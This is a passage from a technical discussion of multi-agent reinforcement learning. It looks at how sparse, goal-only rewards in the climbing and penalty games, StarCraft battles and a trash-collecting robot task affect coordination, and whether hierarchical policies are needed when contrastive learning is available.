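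The StarCraft battles provide less evidence about teams that settle for a safe but mediocre result, because a win-only reward offers no such result. The climbing game would be similar if the players' goal were to reach the payoff of 11. If the partner chooses A with probability q, then A reaches the goal with probability q, and B and C never reach it. A is therefore the best choice whenever q is above zero, and the penalty of −30 makes no difference. The designer has removed the incentive to settle by making the best outcome the goal and ignoring all the others. A reward of 1 for (A, A) and 0 for everything else would have the same effect on ordinary independent Q-learners. In the penalty game, a goal of 10 would remove the incentive to choose the safe action, but the players would still have to agree on A or C.

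### Whether a hierarchy is necessary

These results show that agents can find a sparse reward without a hierarchy. The StarCraft agents learned independently and chose one primitive action at a time, yet they won where independent PPO never did. Like the hierarchical trash collectors, they received feedback before their first success. The trash collectors received it whenever they reached a can or a bin, and the StarCraft agents received it from every outcome that differed from the others.

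No team in these battles had a high-level policy choosing among hand-written goals, so the results do not show that contrastive learning is better than a hierarchy. A hierarchy might learn faster, or the two could work together, with a contrastive critic training the low-level skills.

The trash room would suit a direct comparison, and the result would depend on how the designer described the goal. If the goal were "two cans delivered", every episode without a delivery would have the same outcome, and flat robots would learn nothing from those episodes. If the goal were "both cans at the bins", and each outcome recorded where the cans ended up, a robot that picked up a can and dropped it three squares away would have a useful example. The designer would still have told the robots that the positions of the cans mattered, but would not need to list the steps of a delivery.
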